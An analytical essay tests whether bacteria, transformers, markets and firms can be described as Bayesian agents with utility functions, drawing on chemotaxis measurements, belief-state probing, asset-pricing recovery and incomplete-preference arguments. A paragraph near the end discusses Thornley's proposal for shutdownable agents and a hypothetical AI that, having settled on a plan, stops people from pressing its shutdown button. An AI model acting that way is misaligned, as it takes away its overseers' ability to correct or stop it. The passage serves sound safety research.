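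The cell is too small to compare the concentrations at its two ends, so it compares the current concentration with that of the recent past. It swims in a fairly straight line for about a second, which biologists call a run. Then it tumbles, which points it in a largely random new direction, and runs again. Receptors in its membrane bind the attractant. Enzymes called CheA kinases are attached to these receptors, and the more active they are, the sooner the cell tumbles. When the concentration rises, kinase activity drops within a fraction of a second, so the cell runs for longer. Over the next ten seconds or so the receptors adapt, and the activity returns to its earlier level even if the concentration stays high. This adaptation lets the kinases respond to changes in concentration across a wide range of background levels. The cell therefore moves in a random walk biased toward higher concentrations.

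In *E. coli chemotaxis is information-limited*, Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2021) measured how quickly a cell gets information about the concentration gradient it is swimming in. They held cells in place in a tiny flow chamber, raised and lowered the concentration of an attractant by 10%, and used fluorescent labels to follow the kinase activity of 442 individual cells. In 262 cells, they recorded how much the activity fluctuated at constant concentration. They also tracked free-swimming cells to measure the concentration changes a cell meets as it moves. From these measurements, they calculated that information about the gradient reaches the kinases at about 0.22g² bits per second, where g is the change in the logarithm of the concentration per millimetre. If the concentration rises by 22% per millimetre, g is 0.2 and the rate is about 0.009 bits per second, so the cell needs nearly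 two minutes to collect one bit. To know before each tumble whether it was going up or down the gradient, it would need about one bit every second.

It climbs anyway, because a very slight bias in each run adds up over many runs. The team derived the fastest possible climb for a given information rate I:

v/v₀ ≤ F √(ln 2 × I / 12D)

Here v is the average speed up the gradient, v₀ is the swimming speed, D measures how quickly random buffeting turns the cell, and F depends on how often it runs and tumbles (about 0.53 for a typical cell). In the gradient above, the bound is about 5.8% of the swimming speed, and real cells reach about 3.8%. Across the gradients the team tested, cells climbed at 66% of the maximum speed possible with the information they had, give or take 5 percentage points.

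So the cell uses its information well, but it has very little. Since Howard Berg and Edward Purcell's 1977 analysis, most biophysicists had thought this was because molecules reach the receptors at random, and no cell can measure a concentration more accurately than those arrivals allow. Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2025), in *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules*, tested this at three background concentrations of the amino acid aspartate. They compared how accurately an ideal observer could estimate the concentration's current rate of change from a perfect record of arrivals and from the kinase activity alone. In very shallow gradients, the kinase activity carries at best 1.4% of the information in the arrivals. This rises to about 10% in the steepest gradient they considered, mostly because even a poor sensor can easily detect a steep gradient. Noise in the cell's own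 signalling accounts for most of the loss. The paper has since appeared in *Nature Physics* under a new title, and Kamino (2026), in *E. coli chemosensing accuracy is not limited by stochastic molecule arrivals*, gives the same gap of two orders of magnitude.

Berg and Purcell assumed that a cell must get the direction of the gradient right within a single run. The team's simulated cells climbed the gradient without doing so. Wentworth's remark about tracking relies on much the same assumption, so the result counts against his remark too.

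Mattingly and colleagues suggest several reasons why selection might leave so much information unused. The sensor has to work over a wide range of concentrations, several types of receptor share one array, and a better sensor might use more energy than it is worth. Endres (2026), in *Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?*, adds that cells may not need more information. He cites an argument by Antonio Celani and Massimo Vergassola that *E. coli* follows a maximin strategy, which maximises the cell's minimum uptake of attractant across concentration profiles. This differs from maximising an average over the environments the cell expects. One can often rewrite a maximin rule as expected-utility maximisation under the most unfavourable prior, but that prior would be a mathematical device, and we could infer little from it about the environments the cell's ancestors lived in.

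All of these explanations are compatible with the claim that *E. coli* approximately maximises fitness. This is a weakness of the claim, because if we can add every penalty and constraint to the utility function after seeing the data, the claim fits a cell that discards 99% of the available information as well as it fits one that discards none.

The 66% figure is better evidence, since the experiment could easily have given a much lower one, but it doesn't show that the cell has a world-model. In the team's 2021 model, the best possible climber responds only to the current rate of change, a single number, and needs no map of the sugar or memory of where it has been. The kinase activity isn't itself an estimate of that number. The researchers had to work out mathematically how best to estimate the rate of change from it, so their measurements show how much an observer could learn from the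 kinases, which may be more than the cell represents.

Whole-cell simulations still fall well short of the essay's "complete physical model". The *E. coli* model in *Simultaneous cross-evaluation of heterogeneous E. coli datasets via mechanistic simulation* (Macklin, Ahn-Horst and colleagues, 2020) covered about 43% of the genes with well-characterised functions. This gap hardly matters for chemotaxis, which is one of the best-understood behaviours in biology. Even so, nobody has yet extracted a unique set of beliefs from it.

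### Beliefs inside a transformer

Neural networks are easier to study because researchers can read every parameter and repeat every computation. The essay's example was a GAN, but the most relevant experiments use transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on data from a known source, worked out what an ideal observer would believe after each symbol, and looked for those beliefs inside the network.

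The source is a hidden Markov model, a process that moves between hidden states and emits a symbol at each move. One simple example emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats. An observer who knows this but joins at an unknown point gives each of the three positions a probability of 1/3. If the first symbol is a 1, it is twice as likely to be the fixed 1 as the random bit, so the observer should give a probability of 2/3 that the random bit comes next and 1/3 that the fixed 0 does. If the second symbol is also a 1, it must be the random bit, and the observer knows the position. If the second symbol is a 0, the next symbol is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. In general, if η is the current list of probabilities and T⁽ˣ⁾ is the table of probabilities of moving from one state to another while emitting x, the new belief is ηT⁽ˣ⁾, rescaled to add up to one.

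With three hidden states, every belief is a point in a triangle whose corners each stand for certainty about one state. For a process called Mess3, the theory predicts that the points form a fractal. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on Mess3 and recorded the 64 numbers in its final layer for each input. They then fitted a linear probe, which finds the weighted sums of those numbers that come closest to the correct beliefs. The probe recovered the fractal. A probe fitted to 20% of the inputs also worked on the rest, and when the researchers shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the pattern collapsed into the centre of the triangle.

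The network might have stored only its prediction of the next symbol, which for Mess3 has the same geometry as the belief. A test on a second process ruled this out. That process emits two random bits followed by their exclusive-or, and many of its 36 belief states give the same prediction for the next symbol. Distances between beliefs accounted for 95% of the variation in distances between the network's representations (R² = 0.95), while distances between next-symbol predictions accounted for only 31%. For this process, the probe had to use all the layers together, since no single layer contained the whole belief.

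Shai and colleagues did not test whether the network reaches these beliefs by Bayesian updating. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) describes an algorithm by which attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from earlier symbols, carries out a constrained form of belief updating.

In all this work, the researchers specify a process, compute the beliefs about it and then test whether the network finds them, which is the reverse of Wentworth's question. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends this method to interacting agents. Still, the training data give an independent reason to prefer one interpretation, which was missing for the coin-counter. They don't fully settle which interpretation is right, because infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate the same data. Shai and colleagues expect a network's beliefs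 to be about the states of the smallest one.

Small networks trained only on such data are very different from a real language model. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, gave six open language models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models, with no further training. After 15,000 letters, probes recovered the correct beliefs with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99. The team also intervened on the part of the network that the probe had identified. Inserting the correct belief there left the predictions about as good as before, while inserting an unrelated belief made them much worse, so the language models appear to use this information.

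There are two reasons for caution. First, the researchers chose processes that the models could already predict well. Second, probes on the same activations could also recover the beliefs of an observer with the wrong settings for the process, and did so more accurately than the correct beliefs alone would allow. Decoding a belief therefore does not establish which model of the world the network has.

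Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, used text closer to ordinary language. A language model wrote 400,000 short documents while Jerpelea nudged its activations in one of eight directions at each word or word-piece. The active direction usually stayed the same, and when it changed it moved to a neighbour on a ring. A smaller transformer trained on the documents tracked the hidden direction with a best R² of 0.49. But a control network reached 0.41 after training on text in which the direction jumped at random among all eight, so most of the score did not depend on learning the ring. The first network's internal arrangement of the eight states is stronger evidence that it learned the ring. Of the 2,520 possible orders around a ring, the true order fitted that arrangement best, which was not the case for the control.

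Prediction is a very favourable case for the Bayesian half of Wentworth's premise, because training directly rewards a network for giving the right probabilities. It doesn't test the other half, because a network that only predicts the next symbol need not have goals.

### Does pursuing goals require a model?

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a theorem about systems that do pursue goals. The environment has a finite number of states, all visible to the agent. Each action leads from one state to others with fixed probabilities, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent accepts a wide range of goals, including long sequences of steps, and its chance of achieving each one is close to the best possible. Under these conditions, anyone who can watch how the agent responds to enough goals can work out the environment's transition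 probabilities approximately.

The method is like offering someone bets on a coin to find out how likely they think heads is. Suppose we want to know how often pressing a lever opens a door. We give the agent a choice between two goals. Both require pressing the lever a hundred times, but in one the door must open at most k times, and in the other it must open more than k times. A good agent pursues the more probable goal, and its first move shows which one it has picked. If it switches goals when k is about 70, the door opens about 70% of the time. The error is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of presses.

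This is a selection theorem in Wentworth's sense, and it is stronger than a coherence theorem because the beliefs it recovers are approximately true. It also avoids Ngo's objection that any behaviour fits some utility function, since the observer sets the goals and needs to infer only the beliefs. But the theorem treats the agent as a black box, as inverse reinforcement learning does, so it doesn't locate the model in the agent's workings. It also takes the list of states as given, so it doesn't address the agent's ontology.

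*E. coli* fits the theorem's assumptions poorly because it cannot see the full state of its environment and nobody can give it a hundred-step goal. Richens and colleagues proved that an agent concerned only with immediate outcomes need not contain a recoverable model, and a bacterium that responds to the current rate of change looks more like that kind of agent.

### What would talk of beliefs add to biology?

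Some biologists doubt that agency is a useful idea for organisms in general. In *Biological agency: a concept without a research program* (*Journal of Evolutionary Biology*, 2025), DiFrisco and Gawne criticise the view that all organisms have a capacity for goal-directed activity that neither mechanisms nor natural selection can explain. They find no evidence that this view helps experimental research, and argue that feedback mechanisms, produced by natural selection, explain the same behaviour better.

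Wentworth doesn't hold the view they attack, since he relies on both natural selection and mechanism. But their complaint about usefulness applies to him as well. The account of chemotaxis above needed receptors, kinases, noise and a climbing speed, but not beliefs. Comparing the cell with an ideal did help. Mattingly and colleagues had to calculate what a perfect sensor could do before they could find that noise inside the cell limits its sensing. This supports theories of ideal agents, even for a system that falls far short of the ideal.

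A descriptive theory would have to add predictions that biologists could not easily get from the mechanism alone. Chemotaxis could provide a test. Mattingly and colleagues note that researchers have long selected laboratory strains of *E. coli* in experiments where the migrating cells create steep gradients, which may have reduced the need for an accurate sensor. If biologists could use a theory to infer from each strain's signalling pathway how steep a gradient the cell "expects", they could compare the results with the conditions in which each strain evolved.

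## Does a market have beliefs and a utility function?

Unlike a bacterium, a market produces numbers that look like beliefs. When a contract sells for 30 cents and pays a dollar if a candidate wins, most people conclude that the candidate has about a 30% chance. Wentworth's *Embedded Agency* essay treats such prediction markets as the easy case. Stocks, bonds and options are harder, because their prices depend on both what traders expect and what they want.

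### From prices to probabilities

Suppose next year will bring either a boom or a bust. A bond costs $1 today and pays $1 in either case. A share costs $1.80 and pays $3 in a boom and $1 in a bust. Let a be today's price for a dollar that arrives only in a boom, and b the price for a dollar that arrives only in a bust. The bond is one of each, and the share is three of the first and one of the second, so

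a + b = 1

3a + b = 1.8

This gives a = 0.4 and b = 0.6. Economists call a and b state prices, and the price of every other contract has to be consistent with them. Insurance that pays $2 in a bust, for example, must cost $1.20. If somebody sells it for $1.10, a trader can buy it, issue three bonds for $3 and buy a share for $1.80, which leaves 10 cents. The share pays the $3 owed on the bonds in a boom, and the share's $1 plus the insurance's $2 cover it in a bust, so the trader keeps the 10 cents either way.

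A riskless profit like this is an arbitrage. By the fundamental theorem of asset pricing, a market without arbitrage has positive state prices that account for the price of every asset. Ross (2015), in *The Recovery Theorem*, adds that they are unique if the market is complete, meaning that traders can buy a payoff in any one state separately. In an incomplete market, several sets of state prices may fit the same asset prices. Dividing each state price by the price of a sure dollar gives positive numbers that add up to one, like probabilities.

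Wentworth thought this a better starting point than the theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the best-known argument for expected utility. Their theorem is about preferences among lotteries, such as a 30% chance of an apple and a 70% chance of a pear. If an agent's preferences meet certain conditions, it acts as if it maximises expected utility. But the theorem takes the probabilities in the lotteries as given. In a comment on his essay, Wentworth told Ngo that people got confused when they applied the theorem to real systems because it doesn't explain what a probability physically corresponds to. The asset-pricing theorem derives probabilities from prices and payoffs, together with the argument that anyone whose betting odds break the rules of probability can be made to lose for certain. Wentworth acknowledged that these probabilities may not be unique.

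Wentworth's complaint about von Neumann and Morgenstern is fair, because nobody who studies a market or a cell is given lotteries with known odds. But the asset-pricing theorem shows only that the normalised state prices obey the rules of probability, not that anybody believes them.

### Fear or forecast?

A state price combines how likely the state is with how much people value a dollar in it. Suppose traders think boom and bust equally likely, but a dollar is worth 1.5 times as much to them in a bust, when they are poorer. Multiplying probability by value gives 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for the boom and 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 for the bust. Rescaled to add up to one, the state prices are 0.4 and 0.6. Traders would produce the same prices if they valued a dollar equally in both states and thought a bust 60% likely, or if they thought a bust had a one-in-three chance but valued a dollar three times as much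 in a bust.

Ross reports that the prices of options on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, imply a higher probability of a 25% fall within a month than past returns do. Either the market expects more crashes than have occurred, or investors will pay a great deal to insure against one. Independent estimates of investors' risk aversion do little to settle which, since published values of the usual coefficient range from two or three to 500.

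Ross's recovery theorem also uses what the state prices would be if the economy were in a different state today. Suppose the prices above are those in a boom. In a bust, a dollar paid next year if there is a boom would cost about 27 cents, and a dollar paid next year if there is a bust would cost 40 cents. A sure dollar next year therefore costs $1 in a boom but about 67 cents in a bust. People in a bust need their money now, and the low price they will pay for a later dollar indicates how badly.

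To make this exact, let pᵢⱼ be the price in state i of a dollar in state j, fᵢⱼ the probability of moving from i to j, hᵢ the value of a dollar in state i, and δ the discount for waiting a year. Ross assumes that

pᵢⱼ = δ (hⱼ/hᵢ) fᵢⱼ

The probabilities of leaving any state must add up to one. If zᵢ stands for 1/hᵢ, this requires

Σⱼ pᵢⱼ zⱼ = δ zᵢ

for every i. When the economy can get from any state to any other, perhaps in several steps, these equations have exactly one solution in which every z is positive, apart from a change of scale. Here z is 1 for the boom and 2/3 for the bust, and δ is 0.8. A dollar is worth 1.5 times as much in a bust, and the probability of a bust next year, starting from a boom, is 0.6 × (2/3)/0.8 = 0.5. Prices alone have given both the belief and the attitude to risk.

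They do so only because of Ross's assumption that the value of a dollar depends on the current state and nothing else. If each bust instead lowered incomes permanently, a bust year could multiply the value of a dollar by 1.5 and a boom year leave it unchanged, whichever state the economy started in. With boom and bust still equally likely and δ still 0.8, the state prices would be 0.4 and 0.6 from either starting point. Ross's equations would then give a 60% chance of a bust, although the traders believe it is 50%. Ross's own paper proves more generally that whenever the riskless interest rate is the same in every state, the method returns the normalised state prices.

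Borovička, Hansen and Scheinkman (2014), in *Misspecified Recovery*, made the general objection in response to an earlier version of Ross's paper. With n states, n² observed prices must determine n(n − 1) free probabilities and n² free discount factors, which is impossible without a further assumption. They showed that discount factors usually contain a further component, which Ross's assumption sets to one. They also argued that evidence from asset prices suggests this component is large, and several standard macroeconomic models include it. When it is present, the equations recover a distorted set of probabilities that reflects how markets price risk over very long horizons.

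The method has also done badly on data. Jackwerth and Menner (2020), in *Does the Ross recovery theorem work empirically?*, applied it to S&P 500 options on 380 monthly dates between 1986 and 2017 and tested whether later returns were consistent with the recovered distributions. Four statistical tests rejected this. The recovered averages and variances also failed to predict later returns and volatility. Two much simpler methods passed, one that assumed a standard utility function for investors and one that used only the returns of the past five years. Part of the trouble is that nobody can observe what prices would be in a state the economy isn't in. Researchers have to infer them from options that expire at different dates, and many very different answers fit almost equally well. One version that used machine learning was not rejected, but mainly because its estimates were so noisy, and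 it failed once the researchers imposed reasonable economic constraints.

*Generalized Recovery* (2015) drops the assumption that the chances of moving between states stay the same over time, but it needs prices for more future dates than there are states, or than there are unknowns in the discount factor. According to Jackwerth and Menner, this approach also failed a test against actual returns, although it was better at predicting volatility.

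Even if we assume a utility function, option prices only narrow the market's probabilities to a range. In *The Physical Crash Frontier*, Zhuang (2026) considers an investor who holds the whole market and has a standard degree of risk aversion. Zhuang used weekly option prices from 2013 to 2023 to calculate the range of probabilities, consistent with the quotes, that the market would fall by 10% or more in about a month. The highest probability was typically two to three times the lowest. Even that range depends on a cap on how far the index could rise. Without the cap, a minute chance of an enormous rise could push the lowest crash probability to zero without affecting any quoted price.

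Prices therefore restrict what a market's beliefs could be, and an assumption about preferences narrows them further. This answers the first half of Wentworth's question about markets, but with much less than he asked for. The economist chooses the list of states, so we can't learn the market's own ontology from the calculation, and it gives probabilities for the level of an index rather than a model of how the economy works. The usual assumption about preferences also treats investors as one person.

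### The missing representative agent

In economics, a representative agent is a single imagined utility maximiser whose choices would match those of the whole market. A market with no arbitrage need not have one.

Suppose two traders, A and B, make up a market with 100 units of rice and 100 units of beans. A always spends three quarters of their wealth on rice and the rest on beans, while B does the opposite. If they are equally wealthy, half of all spending goes on each good, so one unit of rice trades for one of beans. If A holds five sixths of the wealth, the share of spending on rice is 3/4 × 5/6 + 1/4 × 1/6, or two thirds, and rice costs twice as much as beans.

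Suppose an outsider offers to buy a little rice at 1.5 units of beans per unit. The traders accept in the first case and refuse in the second. The market's total holdings are the same in both cases, so no utility function defined on those holdings can account for both decisions. Neither trader is making a mistake. The market's decision also depends on a hidden variable, the distribution of wealth between the traders.

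Trading with outsiders can change that variable. Add cash as a third good, and suppose that, starting from equal wealth, an outsider buys 20 units of rice at three times the going price, with each trader selling in proportion to what they hold. A holds most of the rice, so A gets most of the gain. The extra cash pushes up the price of both goods, so when the outsider later pays the same sum for 20 units of beans, the premium over the going price is smaller and B gains less. If the outsider buys the beans first, B does better. Either way, the market ends up with 80 units of each good and the same amount of cash, but rice is slightly more expensive than beans in one case and slightly cheaper in the other.

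### A committee with vetoes

Wentworth's response was *Why Subagents?* (2019), which models such a system as a committee. Its main example is someone who prefers either pepperoni or mushroom pizza to plain cheese, and likes a pizza with both toppings best. This person won't trade pepperoni for mushroom, or mushroom for pepperoni. Their preferences are incomplete because for some pairs of options they neither prefer one nor are indifferent. An indifferent person would accept either trade if it cost nothing. Nobody can take money from this person through a cycle of trades, because they never accept a trade that would start one.

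A committee of two members, each with a veto, would behave in the same way. One member cares only about having pepperoni and the other only about having mushrooms, so their scores are (0, 0) for a plain pizza, (1, 0) for pepperoni, (0, 1) for mushroom and (1, 1) for both. The committee accepts a swap only if neither score falls. In general, if there are finitely many options and the preferences contain no cycles, some finite committee of this kind reproduces them. The smallest number of members that works is called the order dimension of the preferences, which is two here.

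The same device accounts for a market's dependence on its history. Two situations that look identical from outside count as different states if wealth is distributed differently. The traders never agree to move from one to the other, because any trader who would lose wealth vetoes it. Each trader is a subagent, and the market accepts an outside offer if the traders can divide the proceeds so that none is worse off.

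Wentworth thought people were probably like this too, because their choices depend heavily on how they got where they are. He said he would bet that an AI computing someone's preferences from a complete brain scan would find several optimisers negotiating with one another. But the argument covers only choices without uncertainty. *Why Subagents?* conjectures that with uncertainty the members would become Bayesian expected-utility maximisers, but describes the question as wide open. This is a serious gap for a theory of markets, because almost every trade involves uncertainty.

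### Would competent traders use their vetoes?

Suppose the rice and beans traders receive two offers. The first takes one unit of rice from A and gives B two units of beans. The second gives A two units of rice and takes one unit of beans from B. A vetoes the first and B vetoes the second. Accepting both would have given A one more unit of rice and B one more unit of beans, so the committee turned down a sure gain, though it lost nothing it already had.

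Competent traders would notice this and agree to accept both offers. They might agree even if they expected only one offer and didn't know which, provided each thought the possible gain was worth the risk. A market of such traders could have a utility function after all, defined on who owns what instead of on the totals. How the traders divide the gains would depend on what they consider fair, which their individual utility functions do not determine.

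In 2023 Wentworth himself, with Lorell, argued against incomplete preferences on similar grounds. Suppose the pizza committee has a mushroom pizza, which it can swap for pepperoni and then for mushroom with extra cheese. Both members like extra cheese, but the mushroom member vetoes the first swap, and the pepperoni member would veto the second. If they sign a contract to allow both swaps, they get the extra cheese. But a committee bound by the contract gives up pepperoni for mushroom, as if it had a preference between them. The more opportunities the committee has for such contracts, the more it should come to resemble a single agent with complete preferences.

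Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, replied that an agent can avoid the loss without completing its preferences. In Petersen's view, Wentworth and Lorell had assumed an agent that looks only one step ahead and never trades its current option for an incomparable one. Petersen's agent considers whole plans. It rules out any plan that leads to something worse than another plan could have given it, and picks freely among the rest. In the pizza example, it rules out keeping the plain mushroom because mushroom with extra cheese is available, so it may end up with either that or pepperoni. Petersen proved that an agent following this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, and extended the result to choices under uncertainty.

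This agent may still choose the mushroom pizza if we add extra cheese to the pepperoni, so it isn't simply indifferent between the two pizzas it might end up with. If it were, the extra cheese would make it choose the pepperoni every time.

Wentworth answered that the rule only moves the problem to the start, because once the agent has picked a plan, it behaves as though its preferences were complete. Petersen's counterexample was a hungry, thirsty mule that cannot compare hay with water. After the mule's first few steps, we can predict which it will reach, but that doesn't show it preferred one to the other.

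Wentworth and Petersen wanted the word "preference" to capture different things because of a proposal by the philosopher Elliott Thornley for AI systems that do not resist being shut down. His *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025, revised July 2026) suggests training agents to have preferences only between courses of events that last equally long. Such an agent would have no preference between an early shutdown and a late one. Wentworth worried that an agent that had settled on a plan in which nobody presses the shutdown button might then stop people from pressing it. For keeping an agent shutdownable, its later behaviour matters more than how free its first choice was. Petersen agreed that incomplete preferences are not enough and that other parts of Thornley's proposal have to address this problem, but he had not yet worked out formally how the parts combine.

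Petersen's proof refutes the general claim that incomplete preferences force an agent to waste resources, which removes one reason to expect that selection will always produce agents with utility functions. It does less to defend the committee as a model of markets, because Petersen's rule requires something that can compare plans for the whole system, and a market has nobody to do that. Whether a market passes up sure gains depends on whether its traders can find one another, write contracts and enforce them, and often they can't. Wentworth's original observation is still correct that a market can be inexploitable and have no utility function over its total holdings.

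### Firms

Wentworth's 2019 essay does not discuss firms, but a utility function over total holdings, such as profit, is a more plausible description of a firm than of a market. If A and B were departments of one company, a manager could accept both of the offers above and then move rice or beans between the departments, even if one of them objected. A firm can therefore act on its total holdings in a way that two independent traders cannot.

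Competition doesn't guarantee that firms will be like this. If every department loses its budget when the firm goes bankrupt, selection acts on the firm as a unit, and firms whose departments block one another's good deals should tend to disappear. But if a successful team can easily leave and take its customers along, its success no longer depends on the firm's. Competition may then favour teams that serve themselves at the firm's expense, and the firm starts to look like a market again.
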